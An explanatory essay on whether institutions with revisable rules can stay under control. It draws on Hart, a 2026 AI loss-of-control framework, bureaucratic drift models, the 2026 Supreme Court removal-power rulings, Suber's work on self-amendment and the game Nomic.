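# Can institutions with revisable rules stay under control? Evidence from bureaucracies, automated systems and AI

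## What it means to control an institution

An institution is a lasting arrangement of roles and rules through which many people, or machines, act together. Courts, tax agencies, companies, universities and some software systems are examples. Nearly all have revisable rules, which a recognised procedure can change while the institution keeps running. Lawyers, political scientists and engineers have long asked whether the power to change the rules is enough to keep an institution under control. Now that artificial intelligence (AI) does some of the work of institutions, the question also applies to AI.

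Suppose a benefits office decides who gets housing support, and the minister in charge can change any of its rules by signing a page, with no vote or waiting period. But the minister learns about errors only from an audit, which arrives a year after the decisions it covers. If the office handles 2,000 claims a week and a badly worded rule leads staff to refuse one in twenty by mistake, they will have made about 5,200 wrongful refusals by the time the minister reads about the first. The minister could have changed the rule at any time that year, but this power did not help those claimants because the minister did not know about the error.

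### Rules about rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of the kind of power this minister holds. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart distinguishes primary rules, which require or forbid actions such as handing in a payslip or stealing, from secondary rules, which are about the primary rules. Secondary rules establish who may introduce, change or cancel a primary rule, how to recognise one, and who decides whether somebody has broken it.

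Hart illustrates the difference by imagining a society with only primary rules, and so no legislature, courts or officials. Its rules could still change, but only slowly, as habits became duties over the years or as people went from punishing a breach to tolerating it and then to not noticing it. Nobody could decide to change a rule, because such a decision only counts if another rule gives someone the power to make it. Hart calls this defect the "static" character of the rules, and its remedy "rules of change".

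An amendment rule is what Hart calls a rule of change. It sets out who may change the other rules and how. In the benefits office, "claimants must show a payslip" is a primary rule, and "the minister may alter the conditions by signed order" is the amendment rule. Hart wanted to explain what makes something a legal system, not how to control one. An amendment rule gives someone the power to change other rules, but it does not keep that person informed or guarantee that a new rule will change what happens at the counter.

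### Four requirements

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) is more helpful on what else the minister needs. It argues that people who write about losing control of AI rarely define control, and it defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get". The goals must be plausibly attainable and must not be things that would have happened anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, however dependable it is, and someone who wins the lottery honestly did not control the win. This definition leads to four requirements, which the benefits office meets very unevenly.

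The minister must be able to set goals and to change them when they fail or stop making sense. Small goals serve larger ones, so refusing to change a small goal can defeat a larger one. A tourist who insists on taking the usual road to the airport despite a closure misses the flight and then the holiday. A deadlocked parliament fails this requirement because it cannot agree on any goal. Our minister meets it very well because a generous amendment rule allows goals to be reset.

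The office also needs a working control loop, the cycle of noticing what a system does, deciding what to change, and making the change take effect. Its weakness is in noticing, because the audit can confirm what happened last year but is a poor guide to this week. By the time a correction based on it takes effect, the office may have changed. The data can also leave people out. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that cuts routes based on data from its timetable app, and so misses the elderly passengers who never installed it. An audit that samples only appealed refusals would likewise miss everyone who gave up without appealing. Even after a rule change is signed, it has no effect until the new wording reaches the caseworkers' manuals and the software they type into.

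Control also requires capacity. Chin and colleagues take this idea from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, whose "law of requisite variety" (1956) holds that a system can only stay on course if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances that hit it. A heating system too weak for a blizzard lacks capacity, but so does a powerful one whose owner has capped it to save fuel, so Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in practice. The system must also respond in time. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will not keep a room comfortable, however powerful the boiler is. The benefits office has roughly this problem. It could also fail in more ordinary ways, for instance if a factory closed and claims tripled, or if staff knew how to correct a bad decision but their computer form had no button for it.

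The last requirement is that the parts of the system have sufficiently aligned goals. On this account, two goals are aligned when pursuing one helps to achieve the other. They need not be the same goal, and a delivery company need not worry about unrelated goals, such as its driver's wish to learn the guitar. It should worry if it pays a bonus for each parcel scanned at the right address and the driver scans the parcels but keeps them. Similarly, if the benefits office rewards its caseworkers for the number of files they close, and refusing a claim is faster than approving it, the minister can rewrite the eligibility rules every month and still get too many refusals. Hart makes a related distinction between people who treat a rule as a standard for their own conduct and people who treat it only as a sign that punishment may follow. A caseworker in the second group will apply the minister's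 new rule when an inspector is likely to check.

So the power to change rules secures one of the four requirements and helps with parts of the others. The minister also cannot simply maximise all four, because capacity and alignment often trade off, as Chin and colleagues point out. For example, a minister could write a detailed rule for every situation to stop caseworkers gaming the targets. This would reduce gaming, but it would also make it harder for caseworkers to help a claimant whose situation the minister had not foreseen.

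The framework offers concepts and illustrations but does not test anything. It depends heavily on the words "plausibly" and "reliably", which the paper deliberately leaves to context, so it gives no threshold below which control is gone. The requirements also overlap. For example, the late audit described above appeared both as a fault in the loop and as a lack of capacity, and the paper accepts that one failure will often fit several descriptions. The framework is therefore a decent checklist for finding out what went wrong, but it is poorly suited to measuring how much control is left.

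Chin and colleagues take up a deeper objection from Watson and Brezovec, who build on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and hold that nobody can command a social system from outside. People can only disturb it, and it will react according to its own logic. Chin and colleagues reply that the critics' alternative, watching how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it, already looks a lot like indirect control. A shepherd with a dog gets the flock to the right field without directing each sheep. That seems a fair answer as long as the indirect methods work. If they failed, the two sides would describe the same failure in different words.

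### Drift, runaway and capture

Institutions can escape their overseers in several ways, and the remedies differ enough that it pays to keep the names apart.

Drift is an institution's slow movement away from what its principals asked it to do. A principal delegates a task, and an agent carries it out. Chin and colleagues mention research communities whose working goal slides from publishing good research to publishing a lot of it. Observers have reported this shift in psychology and connected it with the field's trouble reproducing its own findings. Such a change can happen without anyone deciding on it, and on any given day there is nothing in particular to stop.

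A runaway is a self-reinforcing process that continues after those entitled to stop it want it stopped. Self-reinforcement is easy to create by accident. Two booksellers on Amazon once used automatic pricing systems that reacted to each other and pushed the price of a single book above 23 million dollars. Two simple rules are enough to cause this. If one seller always charges 1 percent less than the other, and the other always charges 25 percent more than the first, each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, and a 35-dollar book passes 23 million dollars in 63 rounds. A seller who looked at the listing could presumably have ended this in a minute, so the example illustrates self-reinforcement better than it illustrates a full runaway. A bank run fits the whole definition, because each withdrawal gives the next customer a better reason to withdraw, and the run continues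 even though the managers want it to stop from the first hour.

In capture, a narrow group gains the power to set or change the rules and uses it for its own ends. For example, the firm that supplies the benefits office with software might win a seat on the committee that drafts the eligibility conditions, and write them so that only its product can apply them. The amendment rule still works perfectly, which is why the firm benefits from controlling it.

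### Control by whom?

A captured institution may be very well controlled. If the software firm sets goals for the office and gets them, the firm passes the test for control, while the minister and the public fail it. Chin and colleagues state that control is relative to who holds it and at what level. For example, when a truck driver steals the cargo, the driver is in control rather than the company.

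Democratic control is therefore a narrower idea than control. It means that the public, directly or through elected representatives, can learn what a system does, change its rules in time to matter, and replace those in charge. The minister in the earlier example would meet all four requirements for control if errors appeared on a screen within the hour, new rules took effect the same afternoon, the office had capacity to spare and every caseworker was loyal. If the minister then classified the error figures and persuaded the government to postpone the next election, the minister's control would be no weaker and arguably stronger, but the public could no longer see how the office was performing or remove the person who runs it.

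Chin and colleagues describe the general pattern as a contest over freedom to act. Voters limit what a government can do by threatening to vote it out, and a government can limit what voters can do, for example by restricting speech. They add that AI may favour those already in power, who are better placed to use it. But one side can lose control without another gaining it. If a minister cannot see the office's errors, neither the minister nor the voters control them, and perhaps nobody does.

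### Why the question comes up for AI

Most of people's experience with powerful artificial things that are supposed to serve them comes from governments and companies. In *The Handover*, the Cambridge politics professor David Runciman (2023) argues that for several centuries people have been building states and corporations, artificial agents with far more than human power, for their own safety and convenience, without being sure they could control them. The idea goes back to Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) describes the state as an "artificial man" and compares it to a watch. As Runciman reads the comparison, Hobbes's state moves without thinking, as a watch does. It makes things happen on a scale no person could manage, and it is supposed to work whether clever people or fools are running it. Modern states and corporations can also spread from place to place. Much the same blueprint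 has made both Denmark and South Korea rich, though the two countries have little in common.

A magazine review excerpted in Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines* compares the state to a general AI, which serves many purposes, and the corporation to a narrow one with a limited licence. When they go wrong, governments become exploitative and corrupt, while companies let "those making the money" write their own rules, which is a form of capture. Citizens have a sense of control only when the two keep each other in check, a condition Runciman calls the "narrow corridor", borrowing the phrase from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Another reviewer, Blake Smith, points out in *Cyborgs Old & New* that Runciman treats states and corporations both as the model for understanding AI and as the best available means of restraining it, so any fault in how people control them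 affects both the model and the restraint.

Some social scientists would rather not talk about agents. They class AI with markets and bureaucracies as a social technology, a way of organising relations among huge numbers of people by reducing a complicated world to something manageable. A price condenses a factory's costs, an official category condenses a family's circumstances, and a language model condenses an enormous body of text. This always leaves something out, and people have reason to fight over what. These social scientists disagree with Runciman about what AI is, but the question of control arises on either view. Chin and colleagues avoid the dispute by treating a company or an AI system as having goals if it behaves as though it had them, without considering whether it is conscious.

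Runciman's case rests on a resemblance between ministries and software. The resemblance shows that a thing can be hard to control without having a mind, but not that what worked on ministries will work on software. The two differ in at least three ways.

One difference between a ministry and software is speed. A ministry changes as fast as people read circulars and learn new forms, and its mistakes accumulate as fast as people handle files. Software can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone has looked at the first case. Chin and colleagues note that AI has already developed faster than the processes meant to regulate it.

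States and programs also differ in how they are copied. In Runciman's account, states spread by imitation, but no two are identical and transplanting one is harder than it looks. A program can be copied exactly, including its faults. When people do the work, their errors are less likely to coincide. Chin and colleagues contrast this with a market in which three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supplied 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025, so one failure could affect many organisations at once.

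The last is the staff, where Runciman himself sees a limit to the comparison. He writes that the state is built from people and is "no smarter than the rest of us". Neither states nor corporations have so far entirely escaped their human make-up, but he believes thinking machines may change that. The history of institutions should therefore be a fairly good guide to AI where the trouble came from late information, bad incentives or a captured amendment rule, but a much weaker one where problems were corrected because a clerk noticed something odd or deliberately worked slowly.

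## Why agencies drift from their instructions and how politicians respond

Elected politicians hand most of the work of government to officials who stay in their posts when ministers change. Social scientists have offered several explanations for why these officials depart from politicians' instructions. Some are based on what officials know and others on what they want. In one influential theory, disagreement between two politicians is enough to cause the drift.

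### Experts and their political masters

The German sociologist Max Weber argued in the 1910s that bureaucracy was the most efficient way to run any large organisation, and that this made it hard to control. He used the word for any state, church or company with fixed duties, a hierarchy, written files and trained full-time staff. Weber called a politician who takes charge of such an organisation a "dilettante" among experts. The officials know the law and the files, and they remember how earlier attempts at the new minister's ideas turned out.

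Officials can add to this advantage by keeping what they know to themselves, since a poorly informed parliament suits them. Weber regarded the "official secret" as bureaucracy's invention, and he thought officials defended it far beyond areas such as diplomacy, where secrecy had a practical reason. *Max Weber*, a guide to this part of his thought, adds that he attacked the Prussian officials' claim to stand above politics because he believed every bureaucracy has interests of its own.

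Officials also become indispensable, because tax collection, railways and pensions stop if officials stop working. In the text that Oregon State University's *Bureaucracy* reprints, Weber notes that an office tends to carry on even after it has fulfilled its task. He also observes that France had kept much the same administration since Napoleon despite repeated changes of regime, and that an invading army need only replace the top officials to keep a conquered country's offices running.

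The example of the invading army also suggests a reply to Weber, since an administration that serves an invader after a few dismissals is clearly under somebody's control. Weber himself wrote that being indispensable does not make people powerful, or else slaves would have ruled wherever the economy ran on slave labour. In 1918 he also proposed a remedy for secrecy, a parliamentary right of inquiry that would let members have witnesses examined under oath instead of relying on what the ministry chose to tell them. He makes a strong case that politicians depend on officials for information, but is less persuasive about whether officials usually exploit this and what they would want if they did.

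### Oligarchy and the printers' union

Robert Michels, a younger associate of Weber's, asked whether organisations founded to spread democracy could stay democratic. *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his book *Political Parties* (1911), begins by granting that "Democracy is inconceivable without organization." Workers who want something from the state have to organise to get it. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, whose members elected their leaders and could vote them out.

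Michels argued that mass parties come to be run by a few leaders, which he summed up as "Who says organisation, says oligarchy". The members cannot decide things by meeting, because even the best orator cannot make himself heard by ten thousand people, so they choose delegates. The delegates become full-time politicians who learn procedure and finance, run the party newspaper and control the funds. Most members stay away from meetings and are grateful that somebody else is doing the work. A leader who has left the factory for a desk cannot easily go back, so he has a personal reason to hold on to his position. If members complain, he can threaten to resign, knowing that they have nobody to replace him. In time the leaders grow wary of anything that might endanger the organisation, and keeping it going becomes their aim.

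The best-known reply to Michels is *Union Democracy* (1956), in which Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the International Typographical Union, the union of North American printers. Two lasting parties competed for its national offices, and sitting leaders regularly lost. *Union Democracy* attributes this to conditions that weakened Michels's mechanisms. Many printers worked nights and so spent their free time with other printers, in clubs and sports teams that the union's leaders did not run. There they could hear criticism of the leaders and learn to organise. The local branches were older than the national union and kept much of their independence. Printers also earned good wages and had some standing, so a defeated president lost less by returning to the composing room than a miners' leader would have by returning to the pit.

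The printers' union was democratic, and one such case is enough to refute Michels's iron law. But Lipset, Trow and Coleman chose this union because it was so unusual, and they did not expect many others to meet its conditions. Michels's argument still holds as a tendency, which is strongest where leaders control the only channels of information and have no other career to go to. Members of both organisations had the right to vote their leaders out, but the printers also had a second group ready to take over.

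### Bigger budgets or better jobs

The economist William Niskanen, a former Pentagon analyst, assumed in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that the head of an agency wants the largest possible budget, because salary, staff and prestige all grow with it. In his theory, the agency is the only supplier of its service. It knows what the service costs and roughly how much the legislature values it, while the legislature does not know the cost. The agency can therefore make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a set amount of output for a set budget.

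Suppose that Q units of a service, such as road inspections, bring a total benefit of 100Q − Q² and cost 60 each. Each extra inspection adds a little less benefit than the one before.

| Units | Benefit | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 600 | 300 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 30 | 2,100 | 1,800 | 300 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

The best output for the public is 20 inspections, because the twentieth is worth 61 and costs 60, while the twenty-first is worth only 59. But the legislature would still rather have 30 inspections than none, so the agency can raise output until the legislature barely prefers the service to having none. This happens when total benefit equals total cost (100Q − Q² = 60Q), which gives Q = 40. At that point the agency produces twice the efficient output, the last inspection is worth 21 but costs 60, and the surplus has fallen from 400 to 0.

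When the service is cheap, the agency can waste money in a different way. At a cost of 40 per unit, it would ask to produce 50 units, because the benefit peaks there at 2,500. Producing them costs only 2,000, so the agency spends the other 500 of its 2,500 budget on padding.

The agency's advantage depends largely on its ability to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Gary Miller and Terry Moe pointed out in 1983 that a legislature can instead ask the agency to name a price per unit and then decide how many to buy. With the same numbers, if the agency names its true cost of 60, the legislature buys 20 units, which gives the agency a budget of 1,200 and restores the legislature's whole surplus of 400. If the agency exaggerates and asks for 70, the legislature buys only 15 units and the budget shrinks to 1,050. The agency therefore does best by telling the truth, even though the legislature still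 does not know the cost.

In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy agreed with Niskanen that officials are self-interested but denied that they want bigger budgets. He argued that an official who fights for a bigger budget does all the work and shares the gains with the whole agency. Senior officials have the most influence over the budget but often the least to gain from it, since their pay depends on their grade and a larger staff means more things can go wrong. In a pensions office, most of the budget goes straight to pensioners, so officials gain little from an increase. Dunleavy expected senior officials to want interesting policy work in a small, elite unit close to the minister, and to pass routine tasks to contractors or separate agencies. He called this "bureau-shaping".

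Britain's Next Steps programme, which began in 1988, looks like what Dunleavy described. It moved the delivery of services into separate agencies and left small ministries to advise on policy. If officials maximised their budgets, as Niskanen argued, they should have fought the reform hard. But the government had its own reasons for it, so the episode is consistent with Dunleavy's theory without being a strong test of it. The two theories also call for different responses. A minister can restrain Niskanen's officials with a tighter budget, but Dunleavy's officials might volunteer to shrink their ministry, which would leave one more organisation between the minister's order and its execution.

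### How drift survives a legislature that notices it

In papers of 1987 and 1989, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained how an agency can drift even if politicians see everything it does. We can picture policy as a point on a line from 0 (no limits on a polluting industry) to 10 (the strictest limits possible). Everyone prefers policies closer to their own favourite point. A new law needs the consent of two veto holders, who want 4 and 8. They compromise on a statute that sets the policy at 6, and leave an agency whose officials would like 9 to carry it out.

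If the agency delivers 9, the veto holders can agree on a law to overrule it, because both prefer 8 to 9. The agency therefore delivers 8. The veto holder who wants 4 proposes a new law to restore 6, but the other refuses because 8 is exactly what he wants. No other law can pass either, since moving below 8 hurts him and moving above it hurts both. The policy stays two points away from the statute.

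By the same reasoning, an agency that wanted 2 would deliver 4, while one that wanted 7 could deliver 7. The officials can deliver anything from 4 to 8, so they have more freedom when the veto holders are further apart. If both veto holders wanted 6, the officials would have to deliver 6.

The model assumes that the agency moves first and that no court orders it back to the statute. A court might well do so if the statute were precise, but politicians who disagree often write a vague one because they cannot agree on precise terms. The assumption about courts is therefore least realistic when the politicians largely agreed.

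In this example the legislature still has the legal power to amend the statute, but it cannot do so in practice because one of the people whose consent it needs prefers the drift to the original instruction. Whether a rule can be revised in practice therefore depends on what the veto holders want as well as on the procedure. In this model, control is also hard to observe from outside, because an agency that politicians never overrule may be following their wishes closely or may have chosen a policy that they cannot agree to overturn.

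Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle replied in 1989 that a legislature has to worry about later politicians as well as the agency. Suppose an election replaces the veto holder who wanted 4 with one who wants 8. Both veto holders now want 8, so they have no reason to keep the old compromise. An agency that obeys whoever holds office will drop it even sooner, perhaps without waiting for a new law. Horn and Shepsle called this "coalitional drift". A coalition that wants its bargain to last has a reason to shield the agency from later politicians, but doing so also gives the agency more room to pursue its own aims.

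Jonathan Macey argued in 1992 that a legislature can limit both kinds of drift by designing the agency well at the start. For example, an agency that deals with a single industry will probably keep reflecting that industry's wishes whoever is in office. This design would preserve the original bargain if the legislature had wanted to serve the industry, but would make capture by the industry more likely if the legislature had wanted to regulate it.

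### The instruments of control

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast thought procedures were the best answer to drift because they work before the agency has acted. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain its decision, and courts can strike down a rule if the agency skips these steps. In the example above, the veto holder who wants 4 would learn of the plan to deliver 8 before the agency carried it out, and could rally the affected companies against it. Macey was less keen on the delay that procedures cause, because it also gives later legislators and interest groups time to change the policy to suit themselves.

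Budgets give politicians leverage that ordinary laws don't, because annual funding lapses unless the legislature renews it, while a statute stays in force until somebody changes it. The veto holder who wants 4 cannot restore 6 by proposing a law, but he can refuse to pass the agency's budget until the agency backs down. The threat is clumsy because the same budget usually pays for things he wants.

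Politicians can reduce the need for supervision by appointing someone who shares their goals. How well this works depends on how accurately they predict the person's behavior in office. Appointment does not always reduce drift, because a president who likes the direction in which an agency has drifted can appoint a head who will keep it there. Politicians who misjudge an appointee can correct the mistake by removing that person, and the threat of removal may be enough.

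At a hearing, a committee questions officials in public, which helps with the lack of information that worried Weber. Hearings don't change any rules, but the committee can use the answers in a fight over budgets or appointments.

All of these instruments depend on somebody noticing a problem. In 1984, McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways legislators can do this. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading reports, sending out investigators and questioning officials. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups a way to complain and wait to hear from them. Legislators prefer fire alarms because they spend less time on oversight and learn about problems that somebody cares about.

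The imaginary benefits office wrongly refuses 100 of its 2,000 claims each week. Inspectors who reopened 40 files a week at random would find about two of these errors. If one in ten wrongly refused claimants complained, the office would receive ten complaints a week without any inspector opening a file. If the office instead overpaid 100 people a week, hardly anyone would complain, but the inspectors would still find about two cases. An overseer who relies on complaints alone will also miss many mistakes whose victims do not know that something has gone wrong or how to report it, and may receive false alarms from well-organised groups.

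### Two rulings on the power to dismiss

A court ruling on 29 June 2026 considerably expanded the American president's power to dismiss officials. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress gave the FTC five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party, and allowed the president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

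In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that President Trump was entitled to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from such dismissals. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone. He concluded that the president must be able to dismiss those who run the FTC because it exercises this power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

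Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes as "on precarious legal footing". The justices left open what happens to lower-ranking officers and to specialised courts such as the Tax Court. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad" and could extend the president's direct control to nearly all federal employees. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports that the day after the ruling, the justices declined to hear the appeal of a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which safeguards the civil service.

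The U.S. Supreme Court made one large exception on the same day. In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the U.S. central bank, over an allegation of mortgage fraud that predated her appointment and that she denied. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the court voted five to four to keep her in office while her lawsuit continues. The majority upheld the law that lets a president remove a governor only "for cause", and found that Cook was entitled to notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it. Courts may also ask whether the stated cause shows that a governor is unfit, or whether the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement.

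The decision left open whether Trump can dismiss Cook after a proper hearing. Trump responded that his administration would "take appropriate action immediately", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

Roberts traced the exception to the Revolutionary War, when Congress printed so much money that the currency became nearly worthless. Congress then limited its own power by leaving the job to a bank it did not direct. The founders gave two later national banks similar independence because they feared that politicians would manipulate money for short-term ends. On this argument, a principal that knows it will be tempted to change its mind at the worst moment can sometimes get more of what it wants by giving up control.

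The argument is good, but it is hard to see why it should apply only to money. Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised this question in her dissent in *Slaughter*, the FTC case, since politicians may also be tempted to interfere with nuclear safety or an investigation of a donor. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter* and dissented in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

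### Is a stronger president more democratic control?

Roberts presented *Slaughter* as a victory for voters. He argued that commissioners answer to voters through the president, whom voters elect and who chooses and dismisses the commissioners. If the president cannot dismiss them, voters do not know whom to blame. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that an executive of several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, Caruso (2026) similarly objects to officials who set policy and decide cases "with no meaningful check on their power". Caruso wrote it for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a group that litigates against government regulation.

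Protection from dismissal can shelter the wrong people. In a separate opinion agreeing with the majority, Justice Neil Gorsuch gave the example of William Humphrey, the commissioner at the centre of the 1935 case. Humphrey was a former congressman who had lost a race for the Senate. He had close ties to the timber companies of the Northwest, which had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation, and he seems to have owed his post more to party loyalty than to expertise. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to remove him, but the protection Congress had meant for neutral experts stood in the way.

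On the other side, Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Slaughter's view that independence lets commissioners decide "on the merits, about the facts". The article also points out that a president can now dismiss every commissioner from the opposing party and leave the seats empty. A minority commissioner sees the files and can publish a dissent, so she is well placed to act as a "fire alarm" that alerts the public to problems. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans.

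Sotomayor objected on democratic grounds that elected politicians had chosen to make the agencies independent. Congress had passed the protections, and more than a dozen presidents had gone along with them. She conceded that neither she nor the majority could know whether the change would make government more responsive or more oppressive, and she thought this was a reason to leave the decision to officials voters can remove. The ruling also means that Congress can no longer undo the new arrangement with an ordinary law.

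Gorsuch worried that the right to dismiss officials would also give the president control over the powers of independent agencies. Over ninety years Congress had let these agencies write rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, possibly because it believed that no president would control them. The president can now coordinate these powers. Gorsuch wrote that a company out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency but then face a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution from a third. He concluded that "while electoral accountability is a good thing, it cannot be the only thing."

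Congress may find it very hard to take back powers it has delegated, because a president has strong reason to veto the attempt. Gorsuch called this a "ratchet effect". If every member votes, passing a law that gives power to an agency takes 218 representatives and 51 senators, while recovering that power over a veto takes 290 and 67.

The same drift model applies with the president in the agency's place. Suppose Congress wants a policy of 4, the president wants 8, the statute sets 6, and independent commissioners faithfully deliver 6. A president who can dismiss them can move the policy to 8 and veto any law Congress passes to restore 6. If the commissioners had wanted 9, they would already have been delivering 8, and the power to remove them would change nothing. The removal power therefore ends drift towards the officials' own preferences but allows drift towards the president's. The statute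 is no safer than before unless it is precise enough for a court to enforce.

The ruling gives the president more control over agencies. Whether it gives the public more control depends on how well elections discipline him, which is the weak point in Roberts's chain of accountability. Voters choose a president once every four years, on issues from war to taxes, so they can hardly use that vote to express a view about the FTC. A second-term president will never face them again. The case for the ruling is strongest where an agency had escaped the control of both Congress and the White House, because an elected official can now correct it. The case is much weaker where commissioners were following a statute that the president did not want them to follow.

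Congress still has some ways to respond. The Congressional Research Service lists taking powers back, breaking agencies up, and requiring a minimum number of members or a supermajority vote before an agency may act. The president could veto any of these, but not the Senate's refusal to confirm his nominees or either chamber's refusal to pass a budget. Those refusals are therefore probably more useful against a president who likes things as they are, though they can also do a lot of damage. Where an agency already needs a minimum number of members, the Senate can stop it from acting by leaving seats empty, which also halts work that both parties want done. A president can do the same by dismissing enough members.

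## The logic of rules that can change themselves

Congress would need a constitutional amendment to undo the *Slaughter* ruling, and the procedure for passing one, Article V, is itself part of the Constitution. Could Americans use Article V to change Article V? The answer affects how well any rule can protect an institution from the people entitled to change its rules.

### Can an amendment rule amend itself?

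The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued in 1969 that it cannot. He treated legal change as a deduction. Suppose a club can change its rules if, and only if, two-thirds of its members agree. The members want a simple majority to be enough in future, and 70 percent of them vote for this. On Ross's view, the change has to work like this:

1. A change is valid if, and only if, two-thirds of the members vote for it.
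2. Two-thirds of the members voted for the new amendment rule.
3. The new rule is therefore valid, so a change is valid if, and only if, more than half of the members vote for it.

A later proposal with 55 percent support would be invalid under the old rule (step 1) but valid under the new one (step 3). The conclusion of a valid deduction from consistent premises cannot contradict any of them, so Ross concluded that the new rule cannot get its authority from the old one.

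The obvious objection to Ross is that the two rules are never in force at the same time. In *Self-Application*, a chapter of his book *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), the American philosopher Peter Suber replies on Ross's behalf that the old rule is a premise from which the new one is deduced, and a premise must hold throughout a deduction. That is true of deductions, but passing a law may not be one.

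Ross knew that people regard changes to amendment rules as lawful, so he looked for another source of authority for them. He proposed an unwritten higher rule that can never change. Under it, people must obey the authority that the amendment rule sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. Similarly, parents can tell their children to obey the babysitter, and then anyone the babysitter names as a replacement.

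In *A Fossilised Constitution?*, Virgílio Afonso da Silva (2004) objects that Ross gave no reason to choose this higher rule over any other, such as one that lets citizens resist every successor. He also repeats an argument by Norbert Hoerster about settlers who found a community on a desert island. A hundred generations later, after many changes to the amendment rule, their descendants would need to know only which amendment rule people now accept, not what the founders had agreed.

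Hart had answered an earlier version of Ross's argument in 1964. According to Suber's *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, Hart replied that a legislature making a new rule is not drawing an inference, so it is unclear why this principle of logic should apply. Ross had also held that a law referring to itself is meaningless, as "this statement is false" seems to be. Hart's counterexample was a clause that forbids amending anything in its section, including the clause itself. The clause is understandable because the section contains other rules for it to refer to.

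Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, thinks the contradiction is probably real but harmless. He builds on Hart's view that the most basic rules of a legal system are law because officials use them and the public goes along. In the same way, a new amendment rule becomes law when people accept it, even if logicians object. As evidence, Suber notes that 47 American states have amended their own amendment rules, and he found no court that had struck down such a change. He also argues that Ross's view would rule out law altogether, because if every valid law had to follow from an earlier valid law, a legal system would need an infinite series of earlier laws, which none has.

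Under Britain's Parliament Act 1911, the elected House of Commons could pass most laws without the consent of the House of Lords, provided it passed them in three successive sessions over two years. In 1949 the Commons used this procedure to shorten the procedure itself to two sessions over one year. The Commons passed the Hunting Act 2004 under the shorter procedure, and supporters of fox hunting challenged the Act in court, arguing that the 1949 change was invalid.

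All nine judges of the country's highest court rejected the claim in 2005. According to a UK Parliament briefing, they relied mainly on the wording and history of the 1911 Act. But Lord Hope also made an argument very close to Suber's answer. He said that both main parties had used the 1949 timetable and both Houses had treated the resulting laws as valid, and he did not think a court could ignore this.

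Basing law on acceptance still has problems. Suber, in *Hart's Theory of Acceptance*, points out that Hart sometimes requires only officials to accept the law and sometimes requires citizens to accept it too, and that citizens can count as accepting laws they have never heard of. The theory also explains what makes a rule law, but not whether it ought to be law. If a software firm gained control of the benefits office's amendment rule, the firm's rules would be valid under the theory for as long as people went along with them.

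### Nomic

Suber invented the game Nomic in 1982 to illustrate his argument. On each turn, a player proposes a rule change, the others vote on it, and the player throws a die for points. The starting rules, which Suber published with a commentary as *Nomic*, have two tiers. Thirteen "mutable" rules cover matters such as scoring and the majority needed for a change. Sixteen "immutable" rules cover basics such as every player's right to vote, and they prevail in any conflict with a mutable rule. Players can change an immutable rule only after agreeing unanimously to make it mutable. Rule 115 expressly allows a change that repeals the rule authorizing it.

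Suber describes the two tiers as insurance against "our anticipated weak moments", but he did not want any rule to be completely unchangeable. When a German philosopher wrote to him that players should not be able to repeal the duty to obey the rules, Suber replied in his commentary that players who do so "deserve what they get".

Immutable rules may protect players very little, as a game with five players shows. After the second round, a simple majority is enough to change a mutable rule. Three players could then amend the mutable rule that gives everyone one vote and award themselves ten each. The other two would keep their right to vote, which an immutable rule protects, but they would have only 2 votes out of 32. If one of the three later changed sides, the remaining two would still win by 20 to 12.

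The three could also make their new voting rule immutable by majority vote, because the starting rules require unanimity only for the opposite change. From then on, any one of them could block a return to equal votes. Hungary's governing party entrenched its own rules in a broadly similar way after 2010. In *A Game of Self-Amendment*, Suber mentions revolutions, "oppressive coups" and restorations of popular rule in real games of Nomic.

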